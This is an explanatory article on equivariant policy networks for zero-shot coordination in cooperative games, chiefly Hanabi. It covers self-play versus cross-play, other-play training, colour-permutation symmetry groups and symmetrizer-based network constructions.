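# Equivariant policy networks for coordination in cooperative games

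## What goes wrong when agents settle a game's symmetries arbitrarily?

An equivariant policy network is a neural network that chooses actions in a game and has the game's symmetries built into its structure. If someone relabels the network's input, for instance by swapping the names of two colours, its action probabilities are relabelled in the same way. Researchers in multi-agent reinforcement learning, where several programs learn by trial and error in a shared environment, use these networks in cooperative games, in which all players win or lose together. They want agents that can work with partners they never trained with. The main testing ground is Hanabi, a card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and share information through a limited supply of hints.

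Suppose two research groups each train a two-player Hanabi team. One team learns that the hint "blue" means "play your leftmost card", while the other learns to use "red" for this. *Expected Return Symmetries* (Muglich, Forkel and colleagues, 2025) uses this mismatch as its standard example. Nothing in the rules favours blue over red, so neither convention is better, and each team scores well because both of its members learned the same one. When a player from the first team is paired with a player from the second, the first hints "blue" and expects its partner to play the leftmost card. The partner hasn't learned that convention and may well discard a useful card, even though both players are following strategies that worked in training.

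In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) describe this happening between two Hanabi agents from separate training runs. One agent hinted the fifth colour to make its partner discard the first card in its hand, but the other took that hint as an instruction to play its second card.

### The rules of Hanabi

The deck has 50 cards in five colours (red, green, blue, yellow and white) and five ranks. Each colour has three 1s, two 2s, two 3s, two 4s and one 5. The players try to build one stack per colour, in order from 1 to 5. Each player holds five cards in a game with two or three players, and four cards in a game with four or five.

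On each turn, a player gives a hint, discards a card or plays a card. To give a hint, the player names a colour or a rank and points out every matching card in one partner's hand, which must contain at least one. Each hint uses one information token, and the team starts with eight. Discarding a card recovers a token if the team has fewer than eight. Playing a card succeeds if it is the next card needed for its stack; otherwise, the team loses one of its three fuse tokens. Completing a stack also recovers an information token. After playing or discarding, the player draws a replacement card.

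The game ends when the team completes all five stacks, when it loses its third fuse token, or when the deck runs out and everyone has had one last turn. The score is the number of cards on the stacks, at most 25, but a team that loses all three fuse tokens "bombs out" and scores 0. Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019), who proposed the game as a research benchmark in *The Hanabi Challenge*, note that much of the earlier work let a failed team keep its points. Hu and colleagues also let failed teams keep their points in games with human players.

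Hints are too scarce to describe every card in full. Bard and colleagues calculate that a team can give at most 29 hints in a game, while it needs to play 25 cards, each with a colour and a rank to identify. Good players therefore use hints to convey more than their literal content. A human who hears "this card is red" at the right moment infers that the card is playable, since there was little other reason to mention it. Agents that train together can go further and invent codes that no outsider could infer, and the usual training objective rewards those codes.

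### Self-play and cross-play

The standard model of such a game is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. It has a set of states $S$ and $n$ agents, each with its own sets of actions and observations. When the agents take the joint action $a$ in state $s$, a transition function $T(s' \mid s, a)$ gives the probability of each next state $s'$. An observation function $U$ determines what each agent then sees, and a reward function $R$ gives one reward that all agents share. In Hanabi, the state consists of every hand, the order of the remaining deck, the stacks, the discards and the tokens. Each agent sees all of this except its own hand and the order of the deck.

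Since one observation reveals so little, an agent acts on its history, the sequence of its own past actions and observations:

$$\tau = (a_0, o_1, a_1, o_2, \dots, o_t)$$

Here $a_k$ and $o_k$ are the agent's action and observation at time step $k$, and $t$ is the present step. A policy $\pi^i(a \mid \tau)$ gives the probability that agent $i$ takes action $a$ after history $\tau$. The agents' policies together form a joint policy $\pi$, and its expected return is

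$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots + \gamma^{H-1} r_H \mid \pi\right]$$

where $r_1, r_2, \dots$ are the shared rewards in the order they arrive, $H$ is the length of the game and $\gamma$ is a discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less when it is below 1.

Self-play means training a team to maximise $J(\pi)$, with one learning process in control of every seat. The self-play score is simply the score of a team whose members trained together. Cross-play breaks teams up. If separate training runs produce the two-player joint policies $\pi_A$ and $\pi_B$, their cross-play score is

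$$XP(\pi_A, \pi_B) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[J(\pi_A^1, \pi_B^2) + J(\pi_B^1, \pi_A^2)\right]$$

The superscripts number the seats. The formula averages over two mixed teams because the first seat and the second may call for different play.

The difference is easy to compute in a one-move game from *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025). Two players each choose an action at the same time, and both receive the amount in the table.

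| | Partner picks 1 | Partner picks 2 | Partner picks 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pick 1** | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| **Pick 2** | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| **Pick 3** | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Self-play finds one of the two best joint policies, "both pick 1" or "both pick 2", each of which earns 2. When a player trained to pick 1 is paired with one trained to pick 2, they earn −2. If half of all training runs end in each convention, a random pairing earns 0 on average. Two players who always pick 3 earn 1 even if they were trained separately, but self-play favors the policies that earn 2.

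The same gap is large in Hanabi. Hu and colleagues trained twelve agents with the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD), then the strongest learning method for the game. The agents averaged 23.97 points with their training partners but only 2.52 with each other. More recent methods can fail just as badly. Forkel and colleagues trained four-player teams with a standard algorithm, independent PPO, and measured 24.59 points in self-play against 0.31 in cross-play. These teams received little reward for randomness in their choices, and increasing that reward closed nearly all of the gap.

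The size of the failure depends on how the runs differ and on what the agents can learn. The twelve SAD agents varied in network architecture and random seed. For their games with people, Hu and colleagues chose an existing self-play agent that scored 20.99 with partners that differed from it only in seed. Bard and colleagues found that one type of agent, Rainbow, arrived at nearly the same strategy in every run. Those agents had almost no memory of past play, relied mostly on rank hints, and attached no special meanings to particular colours. Self-play therefore often, but not always, produces arbitrary conventions.

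Hu and colleagues turned the observation into a research problem, which they named zero-shot coordination. The goal is to choose a learning method that lets separately trained agents score well together. Several designers agree on a method, and each uses it to train a joint policy alone, without exchanging random seeds or trained agents. Each designer then contributes one member of their joint policy to a mixed team, which plays without any practice games.

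Designers can agree on a training method and still end up with agents that use different colours. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) assumes that the designers share an algorithm but no labels for actions and observations. Its example is robots that avoid collisions by swerving left or right. Each independent self-play run picks a side at random, so robots from different runs crash half the time when they meet. People solve this problem on roads with a traffic law, which acts as a shared label. Zero-shot coordination concerns cases where no such label exists.

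The problem also differs from ad hoc teamwork, an older line of research in which an agent joins a team that may play in any way. In zero-shot coordination, the partner has had the same kind of preparation, so it is reasonable to look for a strategy both sides would reach independently, such as picking 3 in the table above.

### Which relabellings leave Hanabi unchanged

Blue and red are interchangeable in a precise sense. Let $\phi$ be a relabelling that matches each state, action and observation one-to-one with another. It is a symmetry of the game if, for all states and actions,

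$$T(\phi(s') \mid \phi(s), \phi(a)) = T(s' \mid s, a), \qquad R(\phi(s'), \phi(a)) = R(s', a)$$

and the observation function satisfies the corresponding equation. Exchanging blue and red in Hanabi means exchanging them everywhere: on the cards, on the stacks, in the hints a player receives and in the hints a player can give. Each colour has the same ten cards and obeys the same rules, and a completed blue stack is worth as much as a completed red one. Someone who watched only the relabelled game could not tell that anything had happened.

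Unlike colors, ranks in Hanabi cannot be exchanged without changing the game, because each stack must be built in order from 1 to 5. Exchanging 2s and 3s preserves the deck, which has equally many of each, but it can turn a legal play into one that loses a fuse token. Exchanging 1s and 5s changes the deck as well, since each color has three 1s and only one 5.

The known symmetries of Hanabi are therefore the $5! = 120$ permutations of its five colours, including the one that changes nothing. Treutlein and colleagues also allow symmetries that exchange the players, but the Hanabi work discussed here uses only the colour permutations.

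A symmetry can relabel a whole strategy too. The relabelled policy $\phi(\pi)$ does under the new names whatever $\pi$ did under the old ones:

$$\phi(\pi)^i(\phi(a) \mid \phi(\tau)) = \pi^i(a \mid \tau)$$

If $\pi$ contains the convention "blue means play" and $\phi$ exchanges blue and red, then $\phi(\pi)$ contains "red means play". The two have equal self-play scores, $J(\phi(\pi)) = J(\pi)$, because swapping the colours leaves the game unchanged. A self-play learner with no built-in colour preference is equally likely to reach either one, so chance decides which it learns. The harm appears when an agent using one convention is paired with an agent using the other. Muglich and colleagues define a joint policy as breaking the symmetry incompatibly if $J(\pi) > XP(\pi, \phi(\pi))$, meaning that an agent scores higher with its training partner than with a relabelled copy of that partner.

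A convention that singles out one colour has five equivalent versions, so two unbiased training runs would match one time in five. Bard and colleagues describe an agent with a much richer code, which used different colour hints to tell its partner which card to play. If each of the five colours stood for a different position in a five-card hand, that code would have 120 equivalent versions, and two runs would agree completely one time in 120.

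### Groups of colour permutations

The 120 permutations of the five colours form a group, called $S_5$. Applying one permutation after another gives a permutation in the set. The set contains the identity, which leaves every colour unchanged, and an inverse for each permutation, which undoes it. A subgroup is a subset of the group that also has these properties. The order of a group is the number of elements in it, so $S_5$ has order 120.

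Two subgroups matter for the experiments with equivariant networks. One is the cyclic group of order 5, written $C_5$, which consists of the rotations of the five colours when they are placed on a circle in the order red, green, blue, yellow, white. A rotation by one step sends red to green, green to blue, and so on, with white going back to red. There are five rotations, counting the rotation by zero steps. Combining two of them always gives another of the five. For example, two steps followed by four make six, which is the same as one. Each rotation can also be undone by another, as three further steps undo a rotation by two.

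The circle's five rotations and five reflections together form the dihedral group of order 10. Each reflection keeps one colour in place and swaps the other four in pairs; the one that keeps blue in place exchanges green with yellow and red with white. Muglich, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2022), in *Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination*, write this group as $D_{10}$; other authors write $D_5$.

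The subgroups $C_5$ and $D_{10}$ leave out most of the 120 relabellings of the five colours. Neither contains the one that swaps red and blue and leaves the other three colours unchanged. But even $C_5$ can map any colour to any other. Exactly one of its rotations turns blue into red, though it also moves the other colours. Two elements of $D_{10}$ and 24 elements of $S_5$ turn blue into red. A method that respects only the five symmetries in $C_5$ can therefore still work against a preference for one colour, with much less computation than the full group would require.

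Not every set of permutations forms a group. For example, the identity and the rotation by one step do not, because applying that rotation twice gives a rotation by two steps, which is not in the set.

### Training against a relabelled partner

Hu and colleagues proposed other-play as a learning method for zero-shot coordination. It keeps the machinery of self-play and changes the partner. In place of $J(\pi^1, \pi^2)$, it maximises

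$$J_{OP}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\phi \sim \Phi}\left[J(\pi^1, \phi(\pi^2))\right]$$

where $\Phi$ is the game's symmetry group and each $\phi$ in it is equally likely. An agent has to do well on average with every relabelled version of its partner. In the table game the only symmetries are the identity and the exchange of actions 1 and 2. "Both pick 1" now earns 2 half the time and −2 the other half, an average of 0. "Both pick 3" earns 1 in either case and comes out as the best policy.

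In a large game nobody can compute that average exactly, so the method samples it. A training episode in two-player Hanabi runs like this:

1. Draw a colour permutation for each agent, independently and with all 120 equally likely.
2. Pass everything an agent observes through that agent's own permutation: its partner's cards, the stacks, the discards and the hints.
3. Let the agent choose an action in its own colour names, and translate the choice back before carrying it out in the real game.
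4. Give both agents the true reward, update the network in the usual way, and draw new permutations for the next episode.

The agents need different permutations. If both wore the same coloured glasses, so to speak, "blue" would still mean the same thing to each of them, and the procedure would amount to ordinary self-play. This also follows from the group structure. Relabelling both agents gives the same return as leaving the first alone and applying the combined relabelling to the second:

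$$J(\phi_1(\pi^1), \phi_2(\pi^2)) = J(\pi^1, \phi_1^{-1}\phi_2(\pi^2))$$

When the draws are independent, $\phi_1^{-1}\phi_2$ is equally likely to be any element of the group, as the objective requires, but when they are identical it is always the identity.

The convention "blue means play" fails when the two agents see the colors differently. Suppose that in one episode the first agent sees green cards as blue, while the second sees them as yellow. When the first agent hints "blue", the real game registers a green hint, and the second agent receives "yellow". Over many episodes, a "blue" hint reaches the other agent as "blue" only one time in five. Playing a card on that signal will therefore mostly waste cards and fuse tokens, so training pushes the agents to drop the convention.

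Permuting the colours preserves any hint meaning that does not depend on a colour's name. Rank hints are unaffected, and a rule such as "hint the colour of a card that its stack needs now" holds under all 120 permutations because it refers to the state of play. Hu and colleagues report that their other-play agents used colour hints mostly to tell a partner to save a card or to clarify a rank hint that followed, which is unusual among experienced human players but easy to understand.

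Some private codes also survive other-play training. One other-play agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". That rule treats all colours alike, so no relabelling can expose it.

Giving up a convention can lower agents' scores in self-play. Hu and colleagues tested this in a game with ten levers, where two players earn a reward only if they pull the same one. The reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Self-play agents settled on a lever worth 1, then failed with partners from other runs, who had settled on other levers. Other-play agents chose the 0.9 lever, the only one with a unique reward, and earned 0.9 both in training and with partners from other runs. The loss was even smaller in Hanabi, where other-play left the SAD agents' self-play score almost unchanged and raised their average cross-play score from 2.52 to 15.32.

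Other-play must be given the symmetries, and it acts only through the training data. The network can still treat blue and red differently, although doing so lowers its average return in training. It has to learn from a great many episodes that 120 differently coloured situations require matching actions. In their 2022 paper, Muglich and colleagues object that nothing guarantees the network will learn this fully, and that other-play cannot help an agent that has already been trained. They propose to "encode symmetry not in the data, but in the network itself". In such a network, swapping blue and red throughout the history also swaps them in the action probabilities, whatever its weights, both before and after training.

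## What does an equivariance requirement allow and forbid?

To state the requirement exactly, choose a group $G$ of the game's symmetries. In Hanabi this can be all 120 colour permutations or a smaller group such as $C_5$. For each relabelling $g$ in $G$, let $g \cdot a$ be the relabelled action, and let $g \cdot \tau$ be the history with every action and observation in it relabelled by $g$. A policy is equivariant with respect to $G$ if

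$$\pi^i(g \cdot a \mid g \cdot \tau) = \pi^i(a \mid \tau)$$

for every agent $i$, relabelling $g$, action $a$ and history $\tau$. Equivalently, $g(\pi) = \pi$: relabelling the policy gives the same policy back. Muglich and colleagues print a slightly different formula for policies, $\pi(g \cdot a \mid \tau) = \pi(a \mid g \cdot \tau)$. It agrees with the one above only for relabellings that undo themselves, such as a swap of two colours. Their equation for networks is the standard one.

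The same $g$ applies to the whole history, so two red hints given on different turns become two hints of the same new colour. The game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten used a looser notion of symmetry in their 1988 theory of how players choose between equilibria, which allowed actions to be relabelled differently at each decision point. Treutlein and colleagues point out that this gives too many symmetries. Players who respected all of them could never learn what each other's messages mean, because a message on one turn would have no connection with the same message on the next.

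### Equivariant and invariant policies

A policy is invariant if relabelling the history does not change its action probabilities, so that $\pi^i(a \mid g \cdot \tau) = \pi^i(a \mid \tau)$. For example, say an agent's partner holds a red 1, which is playable, and a blue 3, which is not. The first row of the table gives the agent's action probabilities. The other two rows give the probabilities after swapping red and blue everywhere, so that the partner holds a blue 1 and a red 3.

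| | Hint red | Hint blue | Discard first card |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Original history** | 70% | 10% | 20% |
| **Colours swapped, equivariant policy** | 10% | 70% | 20% |
| **Colours swapped, invariant policy** | 70% | 10% | 20% |

The equivariant agent still points out the 1 most of the time. The invariant agent now points out the 3, so invariance is the wrong requirement for colour hints.

For actions without a colour, equivariance and invariance are the same requirement, because $g \cdot a = a$ reduces the definition of equivariance to $\pi^i(a \mid g \cdot \tau) = \pi^i(a \mid \tau)$. Fifteen of the twenty moves in two-player Hanabi have no colour: playing any of five cards, discarding any of five cards, and hinting any of five ranks. Permuting the colours therefore leaves a colour-equivariant agent's probabilities for these moves unchanged and permutes only the probabilities of its five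 colour hints.

An equivariance requirement rules out the convention "blue means play". If an agent plays its leftmost card with probability 0.9 after a blue hint, it must do so with the same probability after a red hint in the history with red and blue swapped.

The terminology varies between papers. Treutlein and colleagues call a policy with $g(\pi) = \pi$ "invariant to automorphism", because relabelling leaves the policy as a whole unchanged. They use "equivariant" for learning algorithms, meaning that relabelling the game relabels the policies the algorithm may produce but leaves their probabilities unchanged. They note that self-play may meet this condition. Given nine equivalent levers, for instance, it would settle on each of them in a ninth of all runs, even though every policy it produces favours one lever.

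### Histories that a relabelling leaves unchanged

Sometimes a relabelling has no effect on a history, so that $g \cdot \tau = \tau$. The definition then gives

$$\pi^i(g \cdot a \mid \tau) = \pi^i(g \cdot a \mid g \cdot \tau) = \pi^i(a \mid \tau)$$

If nothing in the history distinguishes two actions that the relabelling exchanges, the policy must choose them with equal probability.

Hu and colleagues illustrate game symmetries with a robot that moves up, down, left or right towards a goal in the middle of a room. Turning the room upside down exchanges "up" and "down". If the robot starts level with the goal, this flip does not change its situation, so an equivariant robot must be as likely to go up as down. This does not hurt its performance, because it only needs to move sideways. If an obstacle blocked the direct path, the robot would have to pick one of the two detours at random. After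 its first step, the history would no longer be symmetric, and the robot could continue the way it had started. Two robots that had to choose the same side without seeing each other would fail half the time.

Equivariance can therefore force a policy to randomise, even though an ordinary Dec-POMDP always has a deterministic optimal joint policy. Hu and colleagues begin with a game in which two players each pull one of ten levers and receive a reward of 1 if they pull the same one. An equivariant player has to pull each lever with probability 1/10, so the pair's average reward is 0.1. Separately trained players cannot do better without shared labels for the levers.

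In Hanabi, the equivariance requirement never forces a tie between two legal colour hints. A legal hint names a colour that the agent can see in its partner's hand, so any permutation that moves this colour also changes the visible hand, and therefore the history. If the partner holds a yellow 2 on the left and a white 2 on the right, swapping the colours puts the white card on the left. An equivariant agent may always hint the left card's colour, since this policy doesn't depend on which colour it is.

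In Hanabi, equivariance links the agent's behaviour in different histories. Once an agent has seen at least four of the five colours, only the identity permutation leaves its history unchanged, so the history has 120 differently coloured versions. The policy may do anything in one of them, and the requirement then fixes what it does in the other 119.

### Equal returns in self-play and other-play

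Other-play scores an agent with relabelled versions of its partner. If the team is equivariant under the game's full symmetry group $\Phi$, relabelling the partner makes no difference, since $\phi(\pi^2) = \pi^2$. It follows that

$$J_{OP}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\phi \sim \Phi}\left[J(\pi^1, \phi(\pi^2))\right] = J(\pi^1, \pi^2) = J(\pi)$$

An equivariant team thus scores as much in other-play as in self-play. Treutlein and colleagues prove the same result for a broader version of other-play, whose symmetries can also swap the players.

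Conversely, any team's other-play return can be obtained with equivariant policies. This return is what the team earns when each player draws its own random relabelling and keeps it for the whole game. Treutlein and colleagues prove that one policy per player can reproduce this behaviour without the initial draw. The policy is equivariant, and after each history it chooses an action with the probability that a player who had made such a draw, and then gone through this history, would choose it. For example, a player who always pulls the first of ten equal levers becomes one who pulls each with equal probability.

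Every other-play return is therefore the self-play return of some equivariant team. The best self-play return among equivariant teams equals the best other-play return among all teams, so the two approaches have the same optimum and differ only in the search method.

The equality holds for a team and its relabelled copies, but two separate training runs may still produce different equivariant policies that work badly together. Equivariance also does not guarantee a good policy. Muglich and colleagues observe that choosing every move uniformly at random is equivariant but is not a good way to coordinate.

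### The ten-lever game

In the lever game from the previous section, the players score 1 if they match on any of nine levers and 0.9 if they match on the tenth. The nine levers are interchangeable, which gives $9! = 362{,}880$ symmetries. The players choose before they have seen anything, and relabelling the levers doesn't change this empty history, so an equivariant player must pull each of the nine with the same probability.

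That leaves one free number, the total probability $p$ that a player puts on the nine levers. Each of them gets $p/9$, and the tenth gets $1 - p$. The players match on a particular one of the nine with probability $(p/9)^2$, and there are nine of these. They match on the tenth with probability $(1-p)^2$. If both use the same $p$, their expected return is

$$J(p) = 9\left(\frac{p}{9}\right)^2 + 0.9(1-p)^2 = \frac{p^2}{9} + 0.9(1-p)^2$$

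The payoff is highest at $p = 0$, where both players always pull the tenth lever and earn 0.9. The equivariance requirement rules out all self-play optima, which earn 1 by agreeing on one of the other nine levers. Muglich and colleagues write that players who maximised their payoff within the equivariant policies would both converge to the 0.9 lever. They are right about the maximum, but a learning algorithm may not reach it.

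Most training methods improve a policy in small steps in the direction that raises its return fastest, a procedure known as gradient ascent. Here the slope is

$$J'(p) = \frac{2p}{9} - 1.8(1-p)$$

which is negative below $p = 81/91 \approx 0.890$ and positive above it. A player that starts by pulling all ten levers with equal probability has $p = 0.9$. This is just above the turning point, with a return of 0.099 and a slope of 0.02. Gradient ascent therefore increases $p$ towards 1, where the return is only $1/9 \approx 0.11$.

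A partner who pulls levers at random matches any choice one time in ten. With this partner, a lever that pays 1 earns 0.1 on average, and the tenth lever earns 0.09. So each player shifts away from the tenth lever, which makes it even less attractive to the other. Once both have abandoned it, neither can gain by going back alone.

Changing the number of levers does not help. With $m$ equivalent levers that pay 1 and a special one that pays $r$, the turning point is at $p = rm/(1+rm)$, while a uniform start has $p = m/(m+1)$. The start is above the turning point whenever $r < 1$, but the special lever is the best choice whenever $r > 1/m$.

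In the original game, gradient ascent leads to the 0.9 lever if the players start by pulling it more than about 11% of the time, instead of 10%, so random starting values could produce either outcome. The three-action game from the previous section is easier. If $p$ is now the total probability of actions 1 and 2, an equivariant pair earns $1 - p^2$, so lowering $p$ always increases the payoff and gradient ascent leads to action 3.

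Other-play faces the same obstacle in the lever game, because its return also depends only on how much probability each player puts on the nine levers. Yet Hu and colleagues' other-play agents settled on the 0.9 lever. Hu and colleagues stored the action probabilities in a table, updated them with the exact gradient and averaged the results over 30 random seeds. Their description of the experiment does not give the starting probabilities. Plain gradient ascent from an exactly uniform policy would have led to an expected return of 1/9, so the agents must have started from a different policy or used a different update rule.

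An equivariance requirement thus removes the bad conventions in this game, but training may still produce a poor policy that satisfies the requirement. A designer can detect this before pairing the agent with an unfamiliar partner, because an equivariant team's training score equals its other-play score. The designer can therefore train several teams and keep the best, for example choosing a team that scores 0.9 over one that scores 0.11.

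### Ties between the best actions

Many agents estimate a value for each action and take the one with the highest. If several actions tie, programs commonly take the one listed first. This reintroduces a preference for some action labels over others, even when the network that computes the values is perfectly equivariant.

If two lever players have ended up at $p = 1$, each of the nine levers has an expected return of 1/9, and the tenth has an expected return of 0. If both players break the tie by taking the lowest number, they always pull lever 1 and earn 1 in self-play. But another designer may have numbered the same levers in a different order, and a partner trained on that numbering matches them only one time in nine. The self-play and other-play returns are then no longer equal. Breaking ties at random makes them equal again, at 1/9.

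An ordinary cross-play test can miss this fault. If all training runs use the same simulator, they share its numbering, and agents from different runs all pull lever 1. Treutlein and colleagues guard against such accidental agreement by applying a random game symmetry to each policy before pairing it with another. (What they call "tie-breaking" is a different operation, which ranks whole policies with equal other-play returns.)

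The problem is less serious in Hanabi, where the symmetries never force two legal colour hints to have equal values. Two hints can still tie by coincidence, and the order of the action list would then decide which colour the agent hints.

### Conventions that remain possible

An equivariant agent can treat two options differently whenever they differ in the game or the history. The tenth lever has its own payoff, so a policy may single it out. In Hanabi, rank hints can still carry special meanings, and so can colour hints if the meaning depends on the state of play. For example, the rule "a hint of the tallest stack's colour means play your leftmost card" is equivariant, because swapping red and blue swaps both the stacks and the hints.

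Players can also base conventions on past events. Once the team has started all five stacks, both players know the order in which the colours were started. They can use the first colour to mean the first card in the hand, the second colour to mean the second card, and so on. This has the same capacity as the forbidden code that ties each colour name to a position, but relabelling the colours relabels the order too, so the rule stays the same. Similarly, in a two-round game with ten equal levers, players who happen to choose the same lever in the first round can choose it again in the second, as Treutlein and colleagues point out. The requirement still allows one training run to produce a policy that uses the order of the stacks forwards and another to produce one that uses it backwards.

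A smaller group leaves more room for such codes. Under $C_5$, the rotations of the colour circle, an agent could use the rule "the next colour after the last card played means discard". Every rotation preserves this rule, although it depends on an arbitrary ordering of the colours. $D_{10}$ forbids the rule because it also includes reflections, which reverse the circle. It still permits rules based on which colours are neighbours, since reflections keep neighbouring colours adjacent. Of these three groups, only the full group $S_5$ forbids every use of the circle.

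The requirement also excludes conventions based on labels that people do share. Hu and colleagues cite the economist Thomas Schelling's puzzle about two friends who lose each other in New York and must each decide where to go. People can solve it because certain places stand out to both of them, for reasons that a list of equivalent options would omit. Likewise, a driver who had to treat left and right alike could not follow a law about which side of the road to use. If both partners are known to share such a convention, the designer can exclude from $G$ the relabellings that would disturb it, so that the policy can use it.

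## How is the symmetry built into the network?

A neural network computes its output from its input and a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights, so a network that is equivariant before an update may not be afterwards. A designer can guarantee equivariance by restricting the weights so that every permitted setting gives an equivariant network, or by leaving the weights free and averaging the network's outputs over relabelled copies of its input. Muglich and colleagues chose averaging for their Hanabi agents, but they adapted it from a method for restricting weights, which is the easier place to start.

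### Layers with tied weights

Most weights belong to linear layers, which multiply a list of numbers by a matrix $W$. Suppose a layer takes one number for each of Hanabi's five colours, such as the height of its stack, and returns one number for each colour, such as a score for hinting it. The matrix then has 25 entries, and $W_{ij}$ determines how much colour $j$'s input affects colour $i$'s output.

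Let $L_g$ be the matrix that applies the relabelling $g$ to the input, and $K_g$ the matrix that applies it to the output. The layer is equivariant if

$$K_g W = W L_g \quad \text{for every } g \text{ in } G$$

This means that relabelling the layer's output gives the same result as relabelling its input. In this example, both matrices permute the five colours, and the equation reduces to $W_{g(i)g(j)} = W_{ij}$. If some relabelling in the group turns red into green and blue into yellow, the weight from blue to red must equal the weight from yellow to green. The layer therefore has one free weight for each class of colour pairs that the group can turn into one another.

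| Group | Relabellings | What a weight may depend on | Free weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Identity only** | 1 | Both colours | 25 |
| **$C_5$** | 5 | Number of steps round the circle from one colour to the other | 5 |
| **$D_{10}$** | 10 | Distance on the circle, in either direction (0, 1 or 2) | 3 |
| **$S_5$** | 120 | Whether the two colours are the same | 2 |

Under the full group, the layer can only compute

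$$y_i = a\,x_i + b\sum_{j \neq i} x_j$$

with the same $a$ and $b$ for every colour. Layers usually also add a constant to each output. Since all three groups can turn any colour into any other, that constant must be the same for all five.

Two weights are too few to play Hanabi well, but a real layer uses many numbers per colour. With 64 numbers per colour going in and 64 coming out, the constraint applies separately to each of the 4,096 pairs of input and output numbers. Each pair has two free weights under $S_5$, so the layer has 8,192, compared with 102,400 if no weights are tied.

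Between linear layers, a network applies a simple nonlinear function to each number separately, for example replacing negative numbers with zero. Relabelling the colours before this step gives the same result as relabelling them after it. A network made by stacking equivariant layers is therefore equivariant too. The first layer turns a relabelled input into a relabelled intermediate result, and the second turns that into a relabelled output.

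van der Pol, Worrall and colleagues (2020), in *MDP Homomorphic Networks*, used such layers in games with a single player who sees the whole state. One was CartPole, in which the player pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. Its state consists of four numbers: the cart's position and speed, and the pole's angle and angular speed. A mirror image reverses the sign of all four and exchanges the two actions. A layer that scores the actions directly from the state would normally have eight weights. The constraint makes the weights for "left" the negatives of those for "right", which leaves four.

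For larger groups, working out the permitted matrices by hand is slow. The method of van der Pol and colleagues finds them numerically, using an operation that they named the symmetrizer:

$$S(W) = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g \in G} K_g^{-1} W L_g$$

Here $|G|$ is the number of relabellings in the group and $K_g^{-1}$ undoes $K_g$. For the five-colour layer under $S_5$, symmetrizing replaces each of the five same-colour weights with the average of those five, and each of the other twenty weights with the average of those twenty. The procedure symmetrizes many random matrices and extracts a minimal set $V_1, \dots, V_r$ whose weighted sums give all the results. Each layer's weight matrix is then $W = c_1V_1 + \dots + c_rV_r$, and training adjusts only the coefficients $c_1, \dots, c_r$.

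In CartPole, a small grid world and the video game Pong, these networks learned faster than ordinary ones. In Breakout, where only the early layers were equivariant, the gain was much smaller. These experiments measured how quickly one agent learned, so they don't show whether equivariance helps agents coordinate with unfamiliar partners.

### Averaging over relabelled inputs

Muglich and colleagues object that constraining every layer costs extra computation and usually rules out the recurrent layers that give an agent its memory. Their method, the equivariant coordinator (EQC), applies the symmetrizer to a whole network:

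$$S(\psi)(x) = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g \in G} K_g^{-1}\,\psi(L_g x)$$

The network is $\psi$, and $x$ is the list of numbers that encodes the agent's history. In Hanabi, $L_g$ permutes the colours in that encoding, while $K_g$ permutes the five outputs for colour hints and leaves the other fifteen unchanged. For each relabelling in the group, the agent relabels its input, runs the network and converts the output back to the original colours. It then averages these outputs.

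In the earlier example, the partner holds a playable red 1 and an unplayable blue 3. Suppose an ordinary network assigns a probability of 70% to hinting red, 10% to hinting blue and 20% to discarding. With the colours swapped, it assigns 30%, 40% and 30% to the same actions. It still prefers to point out the 1, but much less strongly when the 1 is blue.

| | Hint red | Hint blue | Discard |
|---|---|---|---|
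| **Answer to the real history** | 70% | 10% | 20% |
| **Answer to the swapped history** | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| **The same answer, translated back** | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| **Average of the first and third rows** | 55% | 20% | 25% |

If the partner holds the blue 1 and the red 3, the same procedure averages (30%, 40%, 30%) with (10%, 70%, 20%) and gives (20%, 55%, 25%). The two hint probabilities have swapped and the discard probability is unchanged, as equivariance requires.

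The calculation works for any network. To see why, relabel the input by some $h$ in the group before symmetrizing:

$$S(\psi)(L_h x) = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g \in G} K_g^{-1}\,\psi(L_g L_h x)$$

Applying $h$ and then $g$ amounts to a single relabelling, $m = gh$, so $L_gL_h = L_m$. On the output side, $K_m = K_gK_h$, which gives $K_g^{-1} = K_hK_m^{-1}$. As $g$ runs through the group, $m$ also runs through the whole group and takes each value once. The sum therefore contains the same terms as before in a different order, each with an extra $K_h$ in front:

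$$S(\psi)(L_h x) = K_h\,\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{m \in G} K_m^{-1}\,\psi(L_m x) = K_h\,S(\psi)(x)$$

Symmetrizing leaves an already equivariant network unchanged, because $\psi(L_gx) = K_g\psi(x)$ and so every term in the average is $K_g^{-1}K_g\psi(x) = \psi(x)$. Conversely, a network that symmetrizing leaves unchanged must be equivariant, because symmetrizing always produces an equivariant network. The method therefore excludes no equivariant strategy that the original network could represent. It can also serve as a test, since symmetrizing changes an agent's answers only if the agent had not fully learned the symmetry.

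### Why the relabellings must form a group

The proof depends on $m = gh$ ranging over the same set as $g$, which is not true of every collection of relabellings. Take three equal levers, A, B and C, and a network that always pulls A. Let $r$ be the rotation that maps A to B, B to C and C to A.

Suppose the agent averages over only the identity and $r$. Under the identity, the network answers A. Under $r$, it also answers A, which translates back to C. The average is half A and half C, so the agent never pulls B. Since the network ignores its input, this average stays the same after any relabelling. Equivariance would require it to become half B and half A after applying $r$.

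The missing relabelling is $r$ applied twice, which contributes an answer of B. With all three rotations, the agent pulls each lever a third of the time. If averaging over all 120 colour permutations is impractical, the designer therefore has to average over a subgroup, such as $C_5$ or $D_{10}$, rather than an arbitrary fixed set of twenty. The guarantee then covers only that subgroup.

### Averaging values or probabilities

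The proof does not depend on what the network's outputs mean. In the table above, they are probabilities. In the Hanabi agents of Muglich and colleagues, they are estimates of each move's value, and the agents normally take the move with the highest estimate.

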